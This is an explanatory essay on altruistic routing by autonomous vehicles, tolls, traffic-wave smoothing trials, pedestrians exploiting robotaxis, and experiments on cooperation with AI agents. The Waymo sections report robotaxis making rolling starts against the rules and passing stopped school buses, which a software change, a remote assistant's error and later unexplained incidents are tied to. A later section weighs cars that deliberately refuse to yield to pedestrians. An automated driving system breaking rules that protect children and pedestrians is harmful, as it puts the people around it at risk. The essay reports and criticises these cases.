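Unselfish machines can make the whole system worse, at least in theory. A robotaxi that waits for a pedestrian on crutches helps her and delays its passengers only slightly. But a fleet that takes slower routes to spare other drivers a delay may not help anyone overall, because those drivers can change their routes in response.

### Selfish routing

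Suppose two roads lead into a city. The long road always takes one hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the share of cars using it, so it takes an hour only when everybody is on it. The long road is never faster, so drivers who want to save time all take the short road, and every trip takes an hour. This is a routing equilibrium, in which all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route is faster.

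If half the cars took each road, the average trip would take 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 hours. Selfish routing therefore makes the average trip 4/3 as long as it would be under the best arrangement. Researchers call the largest such ratio across a class of networks the price of anarchy. It is at most 4/3 if travel times rise linearly with traffic, but it has no upper limit if they can rise arbitrarily steeply.

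An altruistic agent also counts the delay it causes. If f cars use a road that takes t(f), their total travel time is f·t(f). One more car adds its own time, t(f), and slows each of the f cars by t′(f), the rate at which the road slows down as cars join. The altruistic agent's cost for the road is therefore

t(f) + f·t′(f)

This comes to x + x × 1, or 2x, on the short road. It is 1 on the long road, because an extra car there delays nobody. An altruistic car therefore prefers the long road when more than half the traffic is on the short one.

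| Altruistic share | Altruists' average time | Selfish drivers' time | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |

The first altruists help most. Raising their share from zero to 10% saves an average of 0.09 hours per trip, while raising it from 40% to 50% saves only 0.01, and raising it further saves nothing.

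At 50%, passengers in the altruistic cars spend an hour on the road while selfish drivers spend half an hour. Nobody is worse off than when everyone was selfish, but whether the split is fair depends on how the city defines fairness. A passenger who switched to a selfish car would get home almost half an hour sooner, so a company that advertised altruistic routing could lose customers to one that didn't.

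Gains are also large in other models. In *Altruistic Autonomy*, Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018) found that even slight altruism can reduce total delay by an arbitrarily large factor on some networks. In their traffic simulations, average delay in the best equilibrium with altruistic vehicles was a quarter of that in the worst selfish equilibrium. Part of that gain may come from comparing a worst case with a best one, since some selfish equilibria are much better than others.

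### How altruists can add to the delay

The two-road example works because selfish drivers have nowhere else to go. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, studied a network with more choice. Cars travel from a start to an end, with two junctions, A and B, in between. If f is the share of all cars using a road, and the times are in minutes, the roads take:

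| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Start to A | 10f + 1 |
| A to end | 5f + 8 |
| Start to B | 2f + 7 |
| B to end | 5f + 1 |
| Between A and B | 3f + 1 |
| Start directly to end | f + 18.3 |

When every driver is selfish, about 3% go through A only, 53% go through B only and 44% take the zigzag from A to B. Each of these routes takes 13.892 minutes. The direct road is empty because it would take 18.3 minutes.

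An altruistic car ranks the routes differently, with costs of 18.785 for the route through A, 19.785 for the route through B, 24.785 for the zigzag and 18.3 for the direct road. The first altruists therefore take the direct road, which adds 4.408 minutes to each of their trips. By their calculation this is worthwhile, because even a car that leaves the route through A, where its departure helps least, would save other drivers a total of 4.892 minutes if they all kept to their routes.

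But the other drivers don't keep to their routes. For every 100 altruists who move to the direct road, the routes through A and B lose about 44 and 78 cars, and the zigzag gains about 22. An extra car causes the most delay on the zigzag, so the drivers who switch to it cancel some of the benefit. In the new equilibrium, the other drivers save only 4.382 minutes in total for each car that moved. The move itself adds 4.408 minutes, so total travel time rises by 0.026 minutes for each car that moved.

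This is the start of the curve. If a small share α of the cars is altruistic, the average time is

(1 − α)(13.892 − 4.382α) + α(18.3 + α)

which is about 13.892 + 0.026α + 5.382α². The last term grows because the direct road slows down as more altruists use it, while fewer drivers remain on the other roads to benefit.

| Altruistic share | Selfish drivers' time | Altruists' time | Overall average |
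|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.892 | – | 13.892 |
| 2% | 13.805 | 18.320 | 13.895 |
| 4.5% | 13.695 | 18.345 | 13.905 |
| 100% | – | 12.972 | 12.972 |

Average travel time peaks when about 4.5% of cars are altruistic, at less than 0.1% (under one second per trip) above its starting value. At larger shares, altruists start to use the route through A as well, and by about 6.3% the average is back to its starting value. If every car were altruistic, the average would be 6.6% lower than with none, and the direct road, which the first altruists take even though it is slower for them, would be empty again.

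The harm in this example is tiny and depends on a narrow range of travel times. If the empty direct road took less than about 18.27 minutes, the first altruists would reduce the average travel time. If it took more than about 18.78 minutes, they would choose the route through A and at first change nothing.

### When does altruism help, harm or do nothing?

Yi and Wei give a test for harm that an engineer could apply to a particular network. It assumes that travel times rise in a straight line with traffic and that the routes in use are mathematically independent, which is true if each includes a road that none of the others uses. There must also be a single cheapest route by the altruists' reckoning, and every unused route, including that one, must be strictly slower for selfish drivers. A small share of altruists then increases social cost if

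C − λ + γ > 0

Here C is the travel time on the route that attracts the altruists, λ is everyone's travel time before the altruists arrive, and γ is the rate at which the selfish drivers' time changes as altruists move. In the example, this gives 18.3 − 13.892 − 4.382 = 0.026, so the test correctly predicts the rise. The test applies only to small shares of altruists and is a sufficient condition, so a network that doesn't meet it isn't necessarily safe.

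Their condition for improvement is that no route has more human drivers in the mixed equilibrium than it had when everyone was selfish. If this holds, social cost can't rise. The two-road example meets the condition, because the short road only loses selfish drivers, but the six-road network doesn't, because the zigzag gains them. The condition always holds in networks of parallel roads, or of several sets of parallel roads joined end to end.

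Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, extend the guarantee to series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. On such a network, adding altruists never increases total delay if every car, selfish or altruistic, may use every possible route. Yi and Wei's example is not series-parallel because of the road between A and B. Most city street grids have many such cross-links, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, but altruists wouldn't necessarily do harm there.

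Restricting which roads some cars may use matters even on the simplest networks. Suppose two groups with equal numbers of cars travel between the same two places, connected by three roads. Road 1 always takes 2 hours and road 3 always takes 1 hour. Road 2's travel time is proportional to its traffic, and is 1 hour when it carries one group's worth of cars. The first group may use only roads 1 and 2, perhaps because its cars are robotaxis without permission to drive on road 3. If everyone is selfish, the robotaxis take road 2, the other drivers take road 3, and every trip takes an hour.

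If the robotaxis become altruistic, they count road 2 as 1 + 1 = 2, the same as road 1, so a slight reduction in road 1's time is enough to make them all move to road 1. The other drivers then switch to road 2 until it takes an hour again. The robotaxis' passengers now travel for about 2 hours, and nobody else has gained anything. Total travel time is 1.5 times what it was.

This is the worst possible result for series-parallel networks with straight-line travel times, according to Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. If travel time is a polynomial of degree p, so that its steepest term is a multiple of f to the power p, mixed traffic can be up to

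1 + p × (the smaller group's share of traffic)

times as slow as all-selfish traffic. With p = 1, the limit is 1.05 when 5% of cars are altruistic and 1.5 when half are. Traffic planners commonly use a formula with p = 4, for which the limits are 1.2 and 3. These limits describe the worst network anyone could construct, so they say little about an ordinary one. They do show that the risk is greatest in the middle of a transition from human to autonomous cars and disappears at either end.

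Finally, altruists sometimes make no difference. Yi and Wei prove this for networks where every route takes the same time when empty and travel times on all roads rise with the same power of traffic. When travel times rise linearly, for example, an altruist counts the time added by congestion twice and the empty-road time, which is the same for every route, once. This doesn't change its ranking of the routes, so it chooses as a selfish driver would.

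### Would a central dispatcher do better?

Yi and Wei show that letting one dispatcher route the whole fleet may not help. If travel times are convex, meaning that each extra car slows a road by at least as much as the one before, a dispatcher that minimises social cost reaches the same equilibrium as altruistic cars that choose separately.

This happens because their dispatcher and the human drivers choose at the same time. The dispatcher takes the drivers' routes as given, so it too sends the first cars down the direct road. A dispatcher that predicted how drivers would respond could avoid any increase, because it could always send its cars along the routes that selfish drivers would have taken and keep the average at 13.892 minutes. Planning routes around drivers' predicted responses is called Stackelberg routing. Brown notes that earlier research found that it worked well on simple networks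 but poorly on complex ones.

The altruists in the six-road network therefore have a reasonable objective but a poor forecast. Giving them more concern for other people would not correct it. In a different setting, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, also found that more altruism isn't always better. They trained simulated cars to let others merge onto a motorway, with the objective

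own reward × cos φ + other vehicles' reward × sin φ

A car is entirely selfish at an angle φ of 0° and entirely selfless at 90°. Safety and traffic flow were best at an angle in between.

### Tolls that ignore the map

A city can also give human drivers a reason to act like altruists. A marginal-cost toll charges each driver f·t′(f), the value of the delay that one more car imposes on the rest. If all drivers trade time for money at the same rate, those who minimise time plus toll produce the lowest possible total delay on any network. The toll is easy to administer because the charge for each road depends only on that road's traffic and travel times. The city doesn't need to know how the roads connect, so the toll would still work if a storm closed a bridge.

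However, people differ in how much a toll affects them. In *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, Brown and Marden (2019) studied populations in which some drivers hardly respond to tolls and the city doesn't know how responsive each driver is. They proved that if a network-blind toll like this improves the worst-case result across all networks, it must increase total delay on at least one.

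The proof first rules out most tolls by testing them on very simple networks. For example, drivers may already divide themselves in the best way between two roads, so a safe toll must not disturb them. The only tolls that pass have the form

κ₁·t(f) + κ₂·f·t′(f)

where κ₁ and κ₂ are fixed numbers. If κ₂ is zero, the toll is proportional to travel time. It raises the cost of every route by the same percentage, and nobody changes route. If κ₂ is positive, Brown and Marden can construct a network on which the toll does harm.

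That network has the same layout as Yi and Wei's. Suppose 2,000 cars use it, and f is the number of cars on a road, in thousands. The roads from the start to A and from B to the end take f. The other two outer roads take 1.125 each, the link between A and B takes no time, and the direct road takes 3. Without tolls, every trip takes 2.25. Suppose marginal-cost tolls are then added, but half the drivers ignore them. Those 1,000 drivers all use the zigzag through A and B, which takes 2. The tolls push the other 1,000 onto the direct road, which takes 3. The average trip time rises 11%, to 2.5.

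Brown and Marden's introductory example gives a larger increase, 25%, but it sets the two outer roads at exactly 1. Several routes then tie, so the original traffic pattern is also an equilibrium, and the tolls might cause no harm.

A fleet that adds f·t′(f) to its own travel times chooses routes exactly as toll-paying drivers do, so the theorem's warning applies to the fleet too. The theorem doesn't show that altruistic routing or tolls are a bad idea in any particular city. On parallel roads, marginal-cost tolls are safe as long as the city sets them no higher than would be ideal if every driver were as responsive as the most responsive one. On other networks, a city that knew the network, the amount of traffic and drivers' responses to tolls exactly could calculate fixed tolls that produce the best traffic pattern, although in practice it would have to estimate all three.

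### Smoothing stop-and-go traffic

Field trials have tested another way for a few machines to help everyone else. In dense traffic, one driver slows slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows into a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road. An automated car can absorb the wave by driving at the traffic's average speed and letting the gap ahead grow and shrink. It covers the same distance in the same time with less braking, so its passengers give up very little.

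Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around. They controlled only one car and told the other drivers to follow the car ahead as in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared in every run without any obstacle to cause them, and the researchers let each wave continue for at least 45 seconds before trying to remove it.

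In Experiment A, the controlled car held a set speed whenever the gap was large enough. If it was matching the speed of the car ahead, it began to slow at a gap of 6 metres and stopped at 4.5 metres. These distances grew to 15 and 7.5 metres if it was closing in at 3 metres per second. In Experiment B, a trained person tried to do the same without automation. In Experiment C, the software calculated the target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds.

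| | A: software, set speed | B: trained driver | C: software, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| Fuel use | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Hard braking | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| Cars per hour | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

These figures compare the period when waves first appeared with the best controlled period in the same run, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The car's target speed mattered a good deal. In Experiment A, 7.5 metres per second gave the best results. At 8, the target was faster than the traffic, and a wave returned. At 6.5, the first speed the researchers tried, slightly fewer cars got round the track per hour than before. The trained driver's results also show that much of the benefit comes from the style of driving, whether a person or a machine is driving.

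Nobody can cut in on a circular track with one lane, so the harder test was on Interstate 24 near Nashville, a four-lane motorway carrying more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Researchers put 100 automated vehicles into ordinary traffic there in November 2022. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of the 100, which ran its own control software during the morning rush hour on 16 November. At each moment the software calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first kept the car able to stop if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as it could, the second moved the car towards a target speed, and the third was based on a prediction of what the vehicle ahead would do.

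Roadside cameras showed that the variance of speed was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the car than in the traffic ahead of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations began to reappear about 600 metres back. This is good evidence that one car can calm traffic on an open road, but it comes from one car on one morning. The result also concerns variation in speed, not fuel use or journey time.

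The evidence on energy is less direct. The wider project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy efficient, but its assessment of any savings relies heavily on energy models, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). The researchers checked these models against real vehicles on a test rig. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories built from Nashville camera data to study how much smoothing could reduce emissions.

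The trials don't contradict the routing theorems, because a car that smooths traffic stays on the same road. The theorems may still matter if smoothing works well. The test track carried 14% more cars per hour with smoothing, but this could not attract new traffic. If smoothing made a real motorway faster, some drivers would switch to it from other roads until the routes in use took equally long again. Part of the gain would then go to the roads they had left, and an engineer who measured only the motorway would miss that part.

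## What happens when machines always give way to people?

When automated cars make motorway traffic flow more smoothly, the road may attract extra drivers, who then use up part of the gain. At a crossing, people can take more direct advantage of a machine that gives way to them, by never giving way to it.

In the game of chicken described earlier, a side earns 10 if it goes and the other gives way, 6 if it gives way, and 0 in a collision. A pedestrian facing a human driver must consider that the driver might not stop. If she knows that a robotaxi always will, she does best by going first every time. In a single encounter, this wastes nothing and only determines who waits.

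The delay becomes serious when people keep arriving. Suppose pedestrians reach a crosswalk independently at a rate of λ per second, and a car needs a gap of T seconds between them. Its average wait is

(e^(λT) − 1) / λ − T

With a six-second gap, this gives:

| Pedestrians per minute | Wait if all of them go first | Wait if half let the car go |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 s | 1 s |
| 20 | 13 s | 4 s |
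| 30 | 32 s | 8 s |
| 60 | 396 s | 32 s |

On a quiet street, a machine that always yields to pedestrians waits a second or two. At 60 pedestrians a minute, it would wait more than six minutes, though the real wait would probably be shorter because people often cross in groups and leave longer gaps. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### Millard-Ball's crosswalk

In Millard-Ball's crosswalk model, described in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian gave way to a car with a human driver but went first when the car was self-driving. The pedestrian knew that the self-driving car would follow the law and had no driver who might be drunk or distracted. Liability adds to this effect. According to Maclean's *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, which gives them a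 strong reason to design cars that avoid all contact with pedestrians.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a post about the work, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. UC Santa Cruz reports that he also thought the cars' disadvantage might slow their adoption while cities became friendlier to pedestrians. A city that wants pedestrians to have priority might be content with that.

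The prediction depends on whether people can tell which cars are automated. If they can't, they may wait until they are sure a car has seen them, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out. Suppose the pedestrian in the game loses 990 in a crash and human drivers refuse to give way in 80% of encounters. She gains by stepping out only if the chance that the car keeps going is below 0.4%, so more than 99.5% of cars would have to be automated before she stepped in front of one she couldn't identify. But Waymo's cars carry conspicuous sensors, so a pedestrian can recognise one even where they are rare.

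The predicted gridlock has not happened. Waymo runs a busy service in California, so pedestrians evidently don't stop its cars from working. But this is a weak test of the model, because robotaxis are still a small part of traffic and Waymo has changed how its cars drive. It is unclear whether the closer cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars, described earlier, are a sign of exploitation.

### Do people treat a cooperative machine differently?

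The pedestrian in the model is purely selfish. Real people often let strangers go first, and experiments can test whether they would do the same for a machine. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game once, for real money, and knew whether the partner was a human or an AI agent. The researchers programmed the agent to cooperate as often as people had in the same role, so both kinds of partner offered the same prospects of gain.

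The first experiment used the Trust game. Player one can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust player two. Player two can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave player one with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and exploiting a cooperative partner again raises a player's points from 70 to 100. In Stag Hunt, two cooperators earn 100 each, while a player who defects earns 50 whatever the other does. The researchers designed the last game, Reciprocity, so that one player takes a risk for the other with nothing extra to gain, and the other then decides whether to share the proceeds.

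| Game | Gain from exploiting a cooperator | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (player two) | $0.60 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | $0.60 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | $0.60 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | −$1.00 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (final choice) | $1.00 | 43% | 22% |

Distrust doesn't explain the gaps, because people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human. In Chicken, 67% expected a human partner to cooperate and 70% expected the AI to. In the Trust game, the figures for player two were 79% and 83%. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain the gaps either. In Stag Hunt, people could have finished ahead of a cooperative partner by defecting and accepting a lower payoff, but few did. People who kept everything in Reciprocity reported less guilt when their partner was an AI agent.

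The Trust result is strong, since the odds of cooperating with the AI were about a sixth of the odds with a human. The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are weaker. The team used one-sided tests, and neither gap would quite reach the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test. The evidence is least secure for Chicken, the game that most resembles a crossing. When Trust and Chicken were repeated with 636 people and a different description of the AI, exploitation persisted in Trust, but more people cooperated in Chicken than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

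In most of the experiments, the points the AI earned benefited nobody, and in the rest they benefited an institution. But a robotaxi may be carrying a passenger who is late for work. If people can see inside, they might treat an occupied car more considerately than an empty one.

### Japan and the United States

In a later comparison, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games earlier:

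| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (player two) | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Japanese participants also felt worse about exploiting the AI. On a guilt scale from 0 to 6, those who had done so averaged 2.5, compared with 0.7 for Americans. This difference in guilt may explain the difference in behaviour, but the evidence is only correlational.

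The comparison gives good evidence that exploitation in the Trust game is weaker in Japan, but not that it is absent. Across the games combined, among people in Japan who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with the AI and 69% with a human. If a gap of that size is real, a study this large would detect it only about one time in four. For the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant, and nobody in Japan played Chicken. A robotaxi company expanding to Tokyo would have some reason to expect more courtesy than in San Francisco, but it would still need to observe how people behaved on the street.

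### "Confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's cars became bolder in San Francisco in 2025. SFist, a local news site, described cars starting to roll when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crosswalk, which is technically against the rules but which many human drivers do. William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw them anticipate more and act more assertively in general. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a pedestrian named Schreiber recalled a car accelerating as soon as he had passed its front.

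Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said they had to be in order to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive vehicles disrupt traffic. A passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, according to an extract on Human Progress. She had avoided taking Waymos downtown, but now finds they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver.

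Faster trips also help Waymo's business, so its reason is not purely public-spirited. But residents do complain about the disruption. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), published after the change, a reader still described cars that froze or overreacted at minor obstacles and caused traffic jams. Slashdot's *Should Waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks* includes a test by a columnist, who heard from friends who found the cars too careful on quiet streets and others who found them too aggressive around schools. One setting for the whole fleet probably can't satisfy both groups.

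David Margines, another product director, argued that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what people expect of other drivers. Waymo says the changes made the cars safer, though SFist had not seen the data. The rolling start doesn't take priority from the pedestrian, who has already crossed the car's path, but it leaves less room for error if he drops something and turns back.

### The school buses

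In the same year, Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses, which is generally illegal in the US while the bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast video of one case in September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October.

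Waymo blamed a software change rather than bolder driving in the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Software released on 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly identify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. By this account, a feature meant to help buses led the cars to break a rule that protects the children getting on and off them.

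To fix the fault, Waymo changed the software's priorities so that staying still for the bus's signals came before keeping out of other vehicles' way. It installed the change in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. In a statement reported in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. That is a reason to want its cars on the road, but it is little evidence of whether they obey the rule on stopping for buses.

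NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes another incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

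On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a software fix for school bus violations was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps its total count confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

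Nothing published so far shows that the assertive driving caused these violations, though it may have. Waymo traced the early ones to a specific change in prediction, and a person's mistake contributed to the one in January. But the explanation of the early cases is Waymo's own, and NHTSA has not yet established why most of the others happened.

### Yielding, bluffing or enforcing

A company could have its cars yield to pedestrians every time. This policy protects the pedestrian best in any one encounter and is the easiest to defend in law. But it delays the robotaxi's passengers and everyone behind them, which may include a full bus. Drivers stuck behind a stopped car may also take risks to get past it.

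Traffic signals solve less of this problem than they seem to. If a robotaxi with a green light stops for anyone who steps into the road, a pedestrian facing a red light does best to cross anyway.

Margines argues for matching human custom, which would avoid much of the delay and make the cars easier for others to read. But custom includes rolling starts that break the law, and a car copying the traffic around it in Austin would have passed the school bus. Custom probably also favours bold pedestrians over hesitant ones, such as an older person who waits at the kerb until a driver has clearly stopped. Engineers could copy only careful drivers, as the British draft standard implies, but those drivers may wait the longest.

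A car could also yield unpredictably, so that nobody can count on going first. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of this with a real automated vehicle. The method, Sequential Chicken, divides an approach into short turns in which the car and the pedestrian each choose to go fast or slow. It expresses how bad a collision would be as a delay in seconds. At equilibrium, each side becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer, but some chance always remains that neither will. Once one side slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first.

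Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second, taking short steps so that they moved slowly too. The pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet 572 times, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these cases. The pedestrians behaved roughly as if a collision were only as bad as a three-second delay. This may be because the vehicle was slow and a safety passenger could cut its power. That happened three times, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger. The pedestrians may also have been trying to avoid an uncomfortably close pass rather than a collision.

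The experiment shows that the model can describe such encounters, but the researchers didn't compare their car with one that always yields, so the time it saves is unknown. On a real street, the threat not to yield would also have to be genuine. Suppose a pedestrian gets 10 for going first, 6 for giving way and −1,000,000 for being hit. To make her hesitate, the car must not yield in about four of every million encounters. If she believed this, she would rarely step out and almost nobody would get hurt. But few people could distinguish such a small chance from zero. If everyone treated it as zero and stepped out, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each met 50 pedestrians a day would hit about four people every five days.

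A car that only bluffed, by approaching fast and always braking at the last moment, would stop deterring people once they learned that it always brakes. Soni and Fox suggest that invading people's personal space could replace the threat of a collision. This would be less dangerous but would deliberately frighten people, and those who can't move quickly would have most to fear. The method also favours the stronger side. In a version for unequal opponents, the car yields less often while the pedestrian yields as often as before. A company would struggle to convince a regulator that software drives "safely and legally" if it sometimes deliberately refuses to stop for a person.

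The remaining option is to act against the people who exploit the cars. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, also modelled pedestrians who dominate cautious cars, and suggested that cities might need new traffic regulations. Any fines need not be large. If a pedestrian values her time at $20 an hour, saving ten seconds is worth about 6 cents to her, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $60 fine should deter her if she acts only on the expected cost. The robotaxis' cameras could make a fine much more likely, but a private fleet would then be collecting evidence against pedestrians in a city where residents already worry about what happens to the fleet's data.

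Fines make sense for someone who walks against a red light or stands in front of a car as a joke. They don't fit the crosswalk in Millard-Ball's model, where the pedestrian has the right to cross. Human drivers had made that right risky to use, and self-driving cars made it safe. If robotaxis end up waiting at the crosswalk for minutes at a time, the city could install a signal and enforce it against everyone. Because that would shorten passengers' trips by making pedestrians wait, the city should decide it openly rather than let a company decide it through a software update.

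## How does cooperation change when people act through machines?

People who act through machines still make decisions, but the machine can change how bad the consequences of a selfish choice are and how clearly the person sees them. On a narrow lane without a signal, for example, drivers have to work out between themselves who goes first, and many now have software that brakes or steers if they fail to. Other people don't drive at all and only tell a machine beforehand what they want.

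### Cars that swerve by themselves

In their 2023 experiment, Shirado and colleagues recruited 150 pairs of people in the United States to drive small robot cars over the internet. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, so at least one had to leave the road for them to pass. Cars moved 75% slower off the road. Each driver's bonus started at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached the far end, and a driver who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got nothing. Each pair played ten rounds.

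The main experiment compared four kinds of car. Manual cars only warned the driver of an obstacle. Cars with automatic braking also stopped once, at a fixed distance, but the driver still had to steer around the obstacle. Cars with automatic steering swerved off the road at the last moment, and the fourth kind had both systems. Half of the pairs could send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table gives the share of rounds in which pairs took turns giving way:

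| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Each figure is based on 150 rounds by 15 pairs, so a few pairs can change it a lot. The 24.7% represents 37 rounds, which four pairs could have produced. The difference between manual driving and automatic braking was not statistically significant. The zeros are more convincing, because 30 pairs drove with automatic steering and none ever took turns.

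The payoffs explain much of this. In the game of chicken used earlier, a head-on collision earns 0, but automatic steering prevents it. If both drivers go straight, both cars swerve late and each driver loses a little time. Suppose this costs 3, compared with 4 for swerving by hand:

| | The other goes | The other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **You go** | 7 | 10 |
| **You give way** | 6 | 6 |

With automatic steering, going straight is the better choice whatever the other driver does, and the drivers acted accordingly. In about 96% of cases they had not swerved by the time of the warning, and they approached each other faster than drivers of manual cars did. Drivers of manual cars sent at least one message 42.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those with automatic steering, whose messages often came too late for the other driver to see.

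Automatic braking gave both drivers time to think but did not resolve the conflict, because a stopped car still had to get past the other one. In rounds without messages, automatic braking raised the share in which only one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%, whereas automatic steering lowered it to 4.7%.

### Did the drivers lose anything?

With the payoffs in the table, two drivers who always go straight earn 7 each, while two who take turns average 8, so they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. But the drivers with automatic steering earned more than those in any other condition, including the drivers who took turns. Among pairs who could send messages, average earnings were $0.654 a round with automatic steering and $0.558 with manual driving. The model predicts this if an automatic swerve costs less than 2, because both drivers then earn more than 8 by going straight every time.

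The experiment shows that automatic steering eliminated turn-taking, but not that drivers earned less as a result. They did lose a source of satisfaction, because drivers were more satisfied with their partners when the partners gave way to them, regardless of how much they earned.

Shirado and colleagues also report that purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% of the time with manual cars to 79.3% with automatic steering. This increase overstates how much people's attitudes changed. The measure doesn't count the software's swerves as cooperation by the driver, so people who left the steering to the car tended to be classed as self-interested. Drivers whose values hadn't changed could also drive straight ahead because doing so no longer endangered anyone.

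The cars with both systems provide a test of whether payoffs alone explain how drivers behaved. These cars stopped, then slowed by 75% as they swerved, so an automatic swerve reduced a driver's payoff more than a manual one. If it reduced the payoff by 5, two drivers who both went straight would earn 5 each. Giving way would again be the better response to a driver who went straight, and taking turns would again earn the most. Yet pairs took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even when they could send messages.

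The researchers suggest that the assistance stopped people from seeing the encounter as a shared problem. A simpler possibility is that drivers didn't think coordinating was worth the effort. In this version, a driver who fails to coordinate loses 1, the difference between 5 and 6, whereas a driver in a manual car loses 6.

### Switching the assistance on and off

Another 30 pairs changed systems after the fifth round. The 15 pairs that gained automatic steering soon stopped giving way to each other. The 15 that lost it did not significantly change how often only one driver gave way, how they drove or how much they communicated. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effects of assistance can continue after it is removed.

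The evidence for this is fairly weak. A test of fifteen pairs over five rounds could easily miss a moderate recovery, and pairs may need several rounds to establish turn-taking even if they have never used automatic steering. The researchers compared these pairs with others that kept the system. Comparing them with new pairs in their first five rounds of manual driving would show whether using the system had made cooperation harder.

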